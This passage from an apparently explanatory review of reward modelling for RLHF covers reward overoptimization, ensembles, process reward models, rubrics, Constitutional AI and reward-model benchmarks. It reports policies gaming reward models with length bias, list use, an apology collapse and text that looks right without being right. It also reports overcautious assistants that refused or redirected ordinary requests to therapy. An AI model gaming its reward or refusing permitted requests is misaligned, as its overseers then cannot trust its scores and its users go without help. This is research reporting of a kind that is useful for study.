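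With this procedure alone, the policy got worse at several standard language tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues therefore added a third term to the reward and the KL penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\text{pretraining}}\big[\log\pi(z)\big]$$

The new term, weighted by $\gamma$, rewards the policy for giving high probability to passages $z$ from GPT-3's original training text. It reversed most of the losses without noticeably reducing human preference for the responses. A stronger KL penalty worked less well, because it lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the test results. So although the penalty keeps the policy near the reference, it doesn't reliably preserve particular abilities.

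Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences, so the policy hadn't just learned the original labellers' tastes.

But InstructGPT still made simple mistakes. When someone asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. It also hedged on questions with an obvious answer. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the reward model had learned to reward hedging because they had told labellers to reward humility. They thought the model's greatest limitation was that it usually followed instructions even when the result could cause harm.

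### Refreshing the reward model

Ouyang and colleagues noted that developers can repeat the last two stages with fresh comparisons, but most of their own comparisons came from models trained only on demonstrations. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) made this repetition central to their method in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. At Anthropic, they trained chat assistants with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters on about 162,000 comparisons. Some labellers chose the more helpful of two replies, while others tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful one.

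Bai and colleagues found that their reward models were less reliable at high scores, where there were few training examples. To show this, they split the data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy against the first model. The two models' scores agreed for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the first model gave higher scores than the second, which suggests that the policy was exploiting the first model's errors.

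To fix this, they had labellers compare replies from the best current policy, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained a new reward model and a new policy. They did this about once a week for five weeks, which added 22,000 helpfulness comparisons. Labellers clearly preferred the resulting assistants. A controlled test compared two policies, each trained with about 44,000 comparisons. The first policy's data covered only the earliest models' replies. The second policy's data was divided equally among those replies, replies that a reward model had picked as the best of several, and replies from the refreshed policies. Labellers preferred the second policy.

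Better samples therefore helped even without more data. The test doesn't isolate the effect of the weekly refresh, though, because a third of the mixture came from picking the best replies, and Bai and colleagues think their labellers probably also improved over time. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) support the general approach, writing in *RLHF Workflow* that repeated collection is widely reported to beat training on a fixed dataset by a large margin. They couldn't afford continual human labelling, so they used a preference model trained on public data instead.

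Refreshing also narrowed the next round of data, because reinforcement learning makes a policy's replies less varied. Bai and colleagues partly compensated by showing labellers several versions of the policy at once. Their KL penalty did little to preserve variety, because they set its strength to only 0.001. At that setting, a lead of 0.01 in score would multiply a reply's odds under the target $\pi^*$ by about 22,000. Their policies presumably kept some variety because training stopped long before they reached this target.

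An earlier version of the assistant recommended therapy in response to almost any expression of unhappiness. The harmlessness data identified bad replies but contained few examples of thoughtful responses to harmful requests, so a bare refusal already scored near the top. Training had optimised harmlessness too much and helpfulness too little, which a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed.

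### Why the reward model became central

One reason is that judging is usually easier than writing. A contractor who ranks nine responses supplies 36 comparisons without writing anything. Stiennon and colleagues expected this advantage to matter most where good demonstrations take a lot of skill or time. However, none of these experiments tested preference data against demonstrations at equal cost, and InstructGPT needed both.

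As in the Atari games, a trained reward model can score new samples without further labels. In the style tasks, a reward model trained on 5,000 human choices scored 2 million continuations as the language model trained. Bai and colleagues also had a language model write 369,000 extra prompts.

The same scores are useful without reinforcement learning. A developer can sample several responses and keep the one with the highest score. Bai and colleagues did this when collecting their second batch of data, usually choosing from 16 responses. Ouyang and colleagues used reward scores to select a version of the demonstration-trained model and to find the strongest prompt for GPT-3 in the comparison.

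Developers can also test a reward model separately from the policy. Stiennon and colleagues asked people to improve summaries with small edits. Their larger reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, and a second group of people preferred it 84.1% of the time. When the edit shortened the summary, the figures were 62.6% and 76.4%, which exposed the model's bias towards longer summaries. Bai and colleagues found that, for a reward model trained only on helpfulness, the gap between two replies' scores predicted quite accurately how often labellers would choose the higher-scoring one. But the model also scored a fluent, subtly wrong account of US presidential elections much higher than an honest admission of ignorance.

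PPO does not require such accurate probabilities, since it only trains the policy to score higher. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that there is no good reason to use the score directly as the reward. They did so for simplicity and because earlier work had, and suggest that penalising bad replies more heavily may be better.

Training with a reward model also took more computing. PPO needs the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the value function. For Stiennon and colleagues' larger policy, these four models were the same size and had almost 27 billion parameters in total, and the reinforcement learning took about 320 GPU-days. Ouyang and colleagues kept the reward model at 6 billion parameters even for their largest policy, partly to save computing and partly because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable. Their reinforcement learning stage used about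 twelve times as much computing as the demonstration stage, but less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3.

The training loop was also unstable and highly sensitive to its settings, according to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024). Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same penalty strength but different random seeds could end up at quite different distances from the original model, so in some experiments they adjusted the penalty during training to reach a chosen distance. Stiennon and colleagues gave the value function its own network, separate from the policy's, so that early updates would not damage what the policy had already learned. Bai and colleagues had to stop some runs early because they became too unstable.

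Coding mistakes could be just as damaging. Ziegler and colleagues introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. It also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the text stayed fluent while the policy learned to produce whatever labellers rated lowest. The instructions told labellers to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the prompt. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

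## Gao et al., 2022: optimising a reward model past its usefulness

Stiennon and colleagues had seen labellers' ratings rise and then fall as they optimised a policy further against a reward model. Measuring that curve precisely would take an enormous number of human labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human labellers with another reward model, which can score any number of responses.

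This stand-in was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. Gao and colleagues treated its score, the gold reward, as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. They set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy, usually one with 1.2 billion parameters, against one of these smaller models and checked the results with the gold model.

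They did the optimising in two ways. One was PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, which skips training and keeps whichever of the policy's $n$ responses the small reward model scores highest. Picking a winner still changes the distribution of responses, and its distance from the original policy has a simple formula:

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{bon}}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

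Ten samples give a KL of 1.4, and a thousand give 5.9.

### The two curves

Gao and colleagues shifted and rescaled the scores so that the original policy has an average gold reward of 0 and the gold reward has a variance of 1. They then looked for formulas that give the gold reward $R$ as a function of $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, and settled on these:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}}-\beta_{\text{bon}}\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}}-\beta_{\text{RL}}\log d)$$

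In both formulas, $\alpha$ is the gold reward gained per unit of distance if $\beta$ is zero, and $\beta$ sets how quickly that gain shrinks as the distance grows. Each method has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails near zero distance, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives fitted or extrapolated worse.

The gold reward for best-of-n peaks where its slope, $\alpha-2\beta d$, is zero. This happens at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$, where the gold reward is $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. With the illustrative values $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, the gold reward peaks at 1 when $d=2$, which is a KL of 4, or about 147 samples.

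| Samples per prompt | KL | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Increasing the number of samples from 147 to 60,000 takes about 400 times as much compute and loses a third of the gain. The small reward model's score keeps rising, so a developer who watches only that score sees steady progress. For reinforcement learning, the same calculation gives a peak at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$.

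Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with up to 1,000 samples, then tested it with 60,000 and found that it still fitted. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that have no separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements as the gold reward.

$\beta$ fell smoothly as the number of parameters in the reward model grew. For reinforcement learning, the same $\alpha$ fit reward models of every size. If $\beta$ in the example drops from 0.25 to 0.20, the best-of-n peak moves to $d=2.5$ and its reward rises by a quarter to 1.25, but reaching it takes about 1,400 samples instead of 147.

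This trend comes from one family of models trained on the same labels, so it doesn't show that a large reward model is always more robust than a small one. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs consisting of a good answer and one written to exploit weaknesses in reward models. Their average rates of preferring the good answer ranged from 68% to 84%, and a 20-billion-parameter model did worse than several smaller models from another family on most kinds of attack.

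More comparisons also helped, though the trend was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times didn't raise the gold reward, whereas training on four times as many different comparisons raised it substantially.

A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at almost the same KL. Gao and colleagues had expected the larger policy to exploit the reward model faster. They tested only these two sizes.

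### What the KL penalty did

Gao and colleagues also varied the strength of the KL penalty and found that penalised and unpenalised runs had about the same gold reward at the same distance from the original policy. The penalty eventually kept the policy from moving any further, so it worked like early stopping, which can prevent the gold reward from falling.

At the same KL, penalised runs got higher scores from the small reward model but no higher gold reward, so the penalty widened the gap between the two. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. PPO's clipping also slows the policy's drift, even without an explicit penalty.

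KL is a poor way to compare best-of-n with reinforcement learning. Best-of-n only chooses among responses generated by the original policy, while each step of reinforcement learning builds on the last, so reinforcement learning uses far more KL for the same improvement. In later experiments by Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, best-of-n with 12,500 samples per prompt reached a KL of 8.4, while PPO runs could exceed 150. Best-of-n would need more than $10^{65}$ samples to reach a KL of 150. A policy can also change in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds KL without affecting quality.

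When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against the small reward model's score instead, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning had a larger gap between the two scores at first, but its gold reward reached a higher peak.

### Why the gold reward falls

Part of the explanation is selection. Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed. The responses with the highest scores will tend to be good, but they will also tend to have errors in their favour. If $\hat x$ is how far a response's score lies above average, then its expected true quality lies above average by

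$$\hat x\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

If quality and error vary equally, only half of any apparent gain is real. The real gain still grows as the apparent gain does, so this kind of error can slow the improvement but not reverse it.

The gold reward falls only if the reward model's errors get worse as the policy moves. Gao and colleagues think this happens because the policy leaves the region that the training comparisons covered. If longer answers were usually better in those comparisons, the reward model may learn that longer is always better. Optimisation then pushes the policy to lengths outside the comparisons, where longer answers are no longer better. They attribute most of $\beta$ to this effect, and in other experiments they had seen policies give very long answers where a short one would have been preferable.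 *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a run in which the reward model had accidentally learned to give apologies high scores, and the policy apologised until training collapsed.

One example from the experiments uses the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 samples, a 12-million-parameter reward model selected "A sponge", which it scored at 0.23 and the gold model scored at 0.48. From 100 samples, it selected a description of a tornado, which it scored at 0.90 and the gold model scored at −0.34.

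In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues give more direct evidence that the comparisons leave these regions open. They trained 25 reward models of each size on the same human comparisons, varying only the random seeds. On held-out pairs of summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of just 0.8 points. Yet two models with different pretraining seeds ranked different responses highest, out of the same 16, more than half the time. Reinforcement learning against one of them increased the disagreement. Held-out accuracy is therefore a poor guide to which responses a policy will produce when it is optimised against a particular reward model.

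### The gold reward is a model too

With 30,000 samples, the small reward model chose a description of a pothole as the answer to the riddle. The gold model scored this answer at 0.55, higher than the sponge, so it counts as an improvement in this setup.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only the mismatch between the small reward model and the labels. Labels also differ from what people want, as when Ziegler and colleagues' labellers rewarded copied summaries, and a simulation without people can't detect that difference. The small models and the gold one also shared an architecture, so they may have made some of the same errors, which would lead the study to underestimate the damage. Eisenstein and colleagues saw a similar problem when a large reward model trained on the same comparisons as the smaller ones detected less over-optimisation than a separate language model did.

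### Ensembles and averaged models

If reward models disagree where the data run out, then disagreement can serve as a warning. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models with different random seeds and combined their scores $R_i$ in three ways: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement,

$$R=\frac1k\sum_i R_i-\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_k)$$

Suppose one response gets scores of 3.0, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, and another gets 0.8 from every model. The first has the higher average, 1.0, because a single model overrates it. But the first response's lowest score is 0.4, and its penalised average with $\lambda=0.5$ is about 0.5. Both are below 0.8, so the second response ranks higher under both cautious rules.

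Coste and colleagues used a setup like Gao's, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, and flipped a quarter of the labels in some runs to imitate human disagreement. With best-of-n, the cautious rules showed no over-optimisation, with or without the flipped labels. When labels were noisy, ensembles raised the final gold reward by up to about 75% over a single reward model, although the plain average still over-optimised. With PPO, the cautious rules prevented over-optimisation when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as strong, which lowered its gold reward considerably.

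Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic after testing ensembles on human comparisons. Ensembles helped, especially when their members were pretrained separately. In best-of-n summarisation, the responses chosen by such an ensemble beat the original policy's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for members that shared their pretraining and 85.3% for a single model. But some errors survived because every member made them. After reinforcement learning with an ensemble, about half of a chat assistant's answers contained lists, compared with 8% in the human data. Summaries doubled in length. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries had fewer chances to be wrong because they became shorter and left out numbers.

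An ensemble can't detect an error that all its members share. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that ensembles tend to show uncertainty about close calls but too little about inputs far from their training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. The randomly flipped labels in Coste's experiments are probably easier to handle, because different models can fit random errors differently, whereas a consistent bias in the human labels affects them all.

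Running five reward models also takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) got about the same gold reward from one network with three output layers as from three full networks. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) averaged the models' parameters, which leaves a single network to run. This works only because the models start from the same pretrained network, so their parameters stay close enough for the average to work as a reward model. Each run memorises mislabelled comparisons differently, so averaging removes much of that memorisation and keeps the patterns that all the runs learned.

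A policy trained with six averaged reward models beat one trained with the best single model 79.4% of the time. The language model that judged the outputs had also labelled the training comparisons, so this figure doesn't show whether people would agree. Averaging ten models delayed the collapse in quality but didn't raise the peak. Ramé and colleagues expect the average to rely on length if every model does.

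### Fresh data, and how far to go

Collecting new comparisons from the current policy, as Bai and colleagues did every week, addresses the missing coverage itself. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If a developer covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages and retrains the reward model before each, every stage contributes $\frac dk\big(\alpha-\beta\log\frac dk\big)$, and the total is

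$$d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k)$$

So refreshing adds $\beta d\log k$. This assumes that the coefficients stay the same from stage to stage and that the distances add up. Gao et al. tested neither assumption, and the formula can't hold for very large $k$.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes a version that needs no new labels. As the policy changes, the method refits the reward model to the old comparisons, correcting for how the current policy's responses differ from those in the comparisons. In the experiments, the reward model became more accurate on the current policy's responses and the policy reached a higher final reward, while ordinary PPO stagnated. The correction still depends on the old data containing some relevant examples, so it can't help with behaviour that no comparison covers.

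The remaining option is to stop in time, and the right moment should depend on how much data the reward model had. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit for a simplified case in which every response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL of at most $K$, no policy can gain more than

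$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the chance that a response is a possible answer to a given prompt. The $K$ part explains why the gain starts out proportional to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$: the best of $n$ normal draws lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the average, and choosing it costs a KL of about $\log n-1$. The $M$ part arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and in this model they reveal nothing about any others. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend letting $K$ grow with $\log(pM)$.

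Gao et al. tested the data part of the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, reward models of up to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons ($M$). The highest gold reward under best-of-n grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which rises by only 40% over that range. For the smallest reward model, $\log M$ fitted almost as well. These tests measured the height of the peak, so they support the advice on where to stop only indirectly.

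Aouad and colleagues also repeated the test without best-of-n. They took 8,192 responses per prompt from the reference policy and reweighted them by the exponential of the reward model's score, which approximates the RLHF optimum $\pi^*$ without reinforcement learning. The peak grew with the data in the same way. A different training method would therefore still reproduce the reward model's errors unless it changed the target or used the scores more cautiously.

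## Extensions of the reward model: steps, written critiques, rubrics and disagreement

Ensembles and fresh comparisons can make a reward model's score more accurate, but it is still a single number for a whole response, given without reasons and meant to represent everyone who supplied a comparison. Researchers have tried to remove these limits separately, by training reward models to judge individual steps, write critiques, follow checklists or represent disagreement between people, and by training them on AI-generated labels.

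### Scoring each step

A solution to a mathematics problem can contain nineteen correct steps and one mistake. An outcome reward model is trained only on whether the final answer was right, so it has to learn where solutions go wrong from many examples. A process reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct, given the steps before it.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained both kinds from GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model. For the process model, labellers read machine-written solutions line by line and marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, usually stopping at the first mistake. The training set has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. To compare whole solutions, the researchers multiplied the step probabilities $p_t$:

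$$s(y)=\prod_t p_t$$

When a solution's score is the product of its step scores, ten steps at 0.99 give 0.90. If one of those steps drops to 0.1, the solution's score falls to 0.09. The product also slightly favours short solutions, since thirty steps at 0.99 give only 0.74.

The process model caught an error in a solution to an averaging problem, in which 20 students scored 80, 8 scored 90 and 2 scored 100. The solution correctly wrote the total as 80×20 + 90×8 + 100×2, then incorrectly rewrote it as 80×21 + 90×8 + 100 and got an average of 83.33 instead of 84. The model missed a subtler error in a probability problem, where Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag and Bob returns a random ball. The solution counted five ways for both bags to end up as they began, but there are ten, because Bob briefly holds two balls of the colour he received.

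Lightman and colleagues had each reward model choose among 1,860 solutions per problem. The process model's choices were right on 78.2% of 500 held-out competition problems, well ahead of the outcome model and of taking the most common answer. On 234 questions from newer exams, with 100 solutions each, the process model scored 72.9%, the outcome model 63.8% and the most common answer 61.3%.

These two reward models were trained on different solutions, so the comparison wasn't quite fair. The researchers therefore used the large process model to label solutions for smaller reward models and varied only the kind of label. Step labels produced better reward models at every dataset size. As in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, a model replaced the human labellers, so its mistakes were treated as correct labels.

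For labelling, the researchers mostly picked solutions that the current process model rated highly but whose final answer was wrong, because the model must have misjudged at least one step in each. In the simulated tests, this kind of selection made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient.

On the easiest problems, the outcome model's choices got slightly worse as the number of candidates grew, a small-scale form of over-optimisation, while the process model's choices did not. But Lightman and colleagues never trained a policy against either model. A policy trained on step scores can learn to produce steps that merely seem right, and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that a process reward model is still a learned judge that can be gamed. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that process reward models typically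 failed on problems harder than the standard benchmarks and did worse than language models prompted to criticise each step.

Step labels are also expensive, and later projects have automated them. One method, described in *LeanPRM* (2026), samples several continuations from a given step and checks how many reach the correct answer. If six of eight do, the step might get a label of 0.75. This method requires a known answer, and it can give a bad step a high label if the continuations recover from the error. *LeanPRM* instead takes step labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and uses them to train a verifier for proofs in ordinary language.

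### Written critiques

Unlike a mathematical solution, a letter or a summary doesn't divide naturally into steps. For general requests, a generative reward model writes an assessment of the response and derives the score from it.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, built a 27-billion-parameter reward model at DeepSeek that writes critiques. Given a prompt and one or more responses, it writes principles relevant to the request, critiques each response against them, and scores each from 1 to 10. Because the text is sampled, a second run may produce different principles and scores. A standard reward model gives the same score every time, so running it again adds no information.

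The researchers sum the scores $S_{i,j}$ of response $i$ over $k$ runs:

$$S_i^*=\sum_{j=1}^{k}S_{i,j}$$

Suppose two responses both get 7 in the first run. Over four runs, the first response gets 7, 6, 8 and 7, while the second gets 7, 7, 6 and 6. The totals are 28 and 26, so the extra runs break the tie. Summing the four scores also gives a finer scale, from 4 to 40 instead of 1 to 10.

The model first learns from sampled critiques that gave the right response the highest score, leaving out cases it always gets right. It then goes through reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if it gives the highest score to the response labelled best and −1 otherwise. The labels come from ordinary preference data, so training needs no human-written critiques.

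| Reward model | Average accuracy on preference benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry model, same base model | 68.6% |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 71.3% |
| DeepSeek's model, 1 sample | 67.9% |
| DeepSeek's model, 8 samples | 70.6% |
| DeepSeek's model, 32 samples | 71.0% |
| DeepSeek's model, best 16 of 32 samples | 72.8% |

For the last row, a second reward model judged the critiques and discarded the weaker half. Most of the gain from plain voting came with the first eight samples. When the model always produced its most likely text, removing the step of writing principles lowered accuracy from 69.9% to 67.5%.

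The Bradley-Terry model still did better on responses with a verifiable answer, at 66.7% against 59.8%. It also took much less compute to run. Reinforcement learning may need scores for millions of responses, and writing 32 critiques for each would be slow. Liu and colleagues left the use of critiques in reinforcement learning to future work, so their results show that critiques improve rankings on fixed test sets, but not that the improvement lasts when a model is optimised against the scores.

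The reason a model writes for a score also may not be what determined the score. When the researchers included the correct choice in the prompt to collect more training examples, the model sometimes took a shortcut in its critique, particularly on reasoning tasks.

### A checklist for each prompt

A generative reward model can invent new criteria each time it judges the same prompt. A rubric fixes them in advance. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write a separate checklist for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific questions, usually from a reference answer. If $c_j$ is 1 when a response meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight, the reward is

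$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram patient in the first four hours to correct severe acidosis. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends about 150 at first, because correcting too quickly is dangerous. Gunjal and colleagues weighted essential rubric items at 1.0, important ones at 0.7, optional ones at 0.3 and avoiding pitfalls at 0.9. The seven items in this question's rubric have a total weight of 5.3.

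A response that applies the formula (1.0), shows its working (0.7) and uses the patient's data (0.7), but then recommends the full 780 units, scores 2.4 out of 5.3, or 0.45. A short response that recommends 150 units (1.0), explains why (0.7) and avoids the pitfall (0.9) scores 0.49, so the safe answer wins by only 0.04. This flaw is easy to see and correct in a rubric, but in an ordinary reward model it would be hidden among the parameters.

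Gunjal and colleagues got their best results by giving a language model the whole rubric and asking for one overall rating, which avoids fixed weights for the criteria. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO, a variant of PPO that compares each response with others to the same prompt instead of using a value function. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, their method beat training on direct ratings by up to 31% in relative terms. On a multiple-choice science test, the gain was up to 7%.

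Another experiment helps explain where the gain came from. The researchers trained all the policies on HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Direct rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

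Showing the judge a reference answer raised the score by 7.8 points, and turning that answer into a rubric added another 4.2, so much of the improvement came from better information about the right answer. HealthBench also marks responses with rubrics, which may favour policies trained on rubrics. Labelling rubric items as essential or optional didn't help in this setting, with rubrics scoring 37.2% with the labels and 38.8% without them.

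### Replacing the labellers

Rubrics and critiques rely on language models for work that human labellers used to do. Anthropic had already tried this with comparisons in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which trained an assistant to be harmless without any human labels for harm. People supplied about ten written principles and a few examples.

In the first stage, researchers give a helpful assistant prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, then have it criticise each answer according to a principle and rewrite it. In one example, the assistant first recommends an app for hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and its rewritten answer explains that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. A pretrained model then learns to imitate such revisions and becomes the reference policy.

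In the second stage, this policy writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and a language model chooses the better one according to a principle. These choices replace human comparisons for harmlessness, while people still supply the comparisons for helpfulness. An ordinary reward model learns from both sets of comparisons, and reinforcement learning proceeds as usual.

A language model can also produce better labels than a contractor's single choice, because it gives a probability to each option in a multiple-choice question and so can supply soft labels. Bai and colleagues tested how well models could judge pairs of answers. Having the model reason first improved accuracy, and averaging its probabilities over five attempts improved it slightly more. But a probability of 70% from one language model reflects that model's uncertainty and doesn't show that 70% of people prefer the answer.

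Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to ones trained with human labels for harm. Part of the reason may be that the crowdworkers were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, while the earlier labellers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests. The experiment shows that AI labels can work, and that changing the goal takes only a new list of principles instead of tens of thousands of new human labels. It doesn't show that AI labels are more accurate than human labels collected under the same instructions.

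Bai and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the principles in a fairly ad hoc way for research purposes and that automating supervision could make decisions harder to see. Any bias in the labelling model also affects every comparison it makes.

### Disagreement between people

All of these reward models can still give each response a single score, even when people want different things. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a labeller's choice but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the labeller is.

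To see the effect, suppose everyone values answer A at 0. Answer B is worth 2 to 60% of people and −6 to the other 40%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, people in the first group choose B 88% of the time, and people in the second almost never do. Overall, B wins 53% of comparisons, so a standard reward model scores it 0.12 above A. Yet B's average value is −1.2. The choices reveal little about how strongly the minority objects, because a person can't choose A more often than always. (Averaging assumes that one person's values can be compared with another's, which is itself open to dispute.)

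Distributional preference learning gives each response a range of possible scores. In the example, further comparisons can show that B needs a range. Suppose a third answer is worth −2 to everyone. A reward model that scores B at 0.12 predicts that B will beat the third answer 89% of the time, but B wins only 60% because the minority prefers the third answer. No single score for B fits both comparisons.

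A developer who knows the range can train the model to avoid responses that some people would find very bad. For example, ranking by the score at the tenth percentile puts A at 0 and B at −6. The spread differs from disagreement within an ensemble, which reflects a lack of data and should shrink as comparisons accumulate. *Distributional Preference Learning* links hidden context to jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. The paper does not establish when the method can recover the true distribution of values from comparisons.

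A range of scores doesn't solve every problem. Preferences can also form a cycle, which Bradley-Terry scores can't reproduce. Here is an example, with the predictions of the Bradley-Terry scores that fit it best if every pair gets the same number of comparisons:

| Comparison | People's choices | Best-fitting scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 90% | 70% |
| B over C | 60% | 40% |
| C over A | 60% | 40% |

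The scores are about 0.83 for A, 0.42 for C and 0 for B, so two of the three predictions rank the wrong answer higher. With a weak KL penalty, RLHF would train the policy to give A almost every time, even though people prefer C to A.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) replaces the score with a general preference model, which reads two responses together and predicts which one people will prefer. Training becomes a game between two policies. Each produces a response, and each tries to have its own preferred. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither player can do better by changing alone. In the example, both policies give A and B one time in six each and C two times in three. Against that mixture, every answer wins exactly half the time:

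$$P(A\text{ wins})=\tfrac16(0.5)+\tfrac16(0.9)+\tfrac23(0.4)=0.5$$

The same calculation gives 0.5 for B and C. No other policy can be expected to beat the mixture, but a policy that always gives A loses to one that always gives C 60% of the time.

The solution here is a varied distribution even without a KL penalty, but its probabilities don't measure popularity. Averaged over each answer's two opponents, A wins 65% of comparisons and C only 50%, yet C gets two thirds of the probability. A method that aims to reproduce how often people like each answer would need a different target.

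*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* adds a KL penalty, which makes the equilibrium unique. Its main algorithm trains the policy against a blend of the current and initial policies. The experiments used a dataset of Reddit summaries. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found that the simpler approach of training the policy against itself may be unstable, and proposed a more stable version. Comparing responses in pairs also adds work, since 16 responses need only 16 scores from a standard reward model but form 120 pairs.

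These methods matter most if cycles are common. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) says only that they are quite possible. Combined preferences can form a cycle even when each person's are consistent. If three equal groups rank the answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one.

### Testing reward models

With so many designs, developers need a way to choose between them without training a policy on each. *RewardBench* (2024), an early test, checks whether a reward model scores a good response to a prompt higher than a bad one. Reward models improved on it quickly, but *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF.

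*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test, built mostly from real users' prompts that hadn't appeared in other benchmarks. It has 1,865 prompts in six areas: factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and ties. Outside the ties section, the reward model must pick the one correct response from four, so random guessing scores 25%.

The best model in the 2025 results, a standard reward model with 8 billion parameters, averaged 84.1% and beat much larger language models acting as judges. It scored 98.4% for staying on topic and 96.7% for safety, but only 66.3% for following precise instructions such as answering without the letter "u". Researchers were still using the benchmark in 2026, for example in *Beyond Rubrics*, which tests written guidance for AI judges.

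The ties section covers questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. It checks that every correct answer outscores every wrong one and that the gaps between correct answers are relatively small. The gaps matter because, with a weak KL penalty, even a slightly higher reward for "red" can lead the policy to give that answer almost every time. The other sections measure only whether the reward model scores the best response highest. A reward model could get a perfect score on them and still predict that people choose the better response 99% of the time when the true figure is 60%. *Beyond Rubrics* left out the ties section because it didn't fit the study's format.

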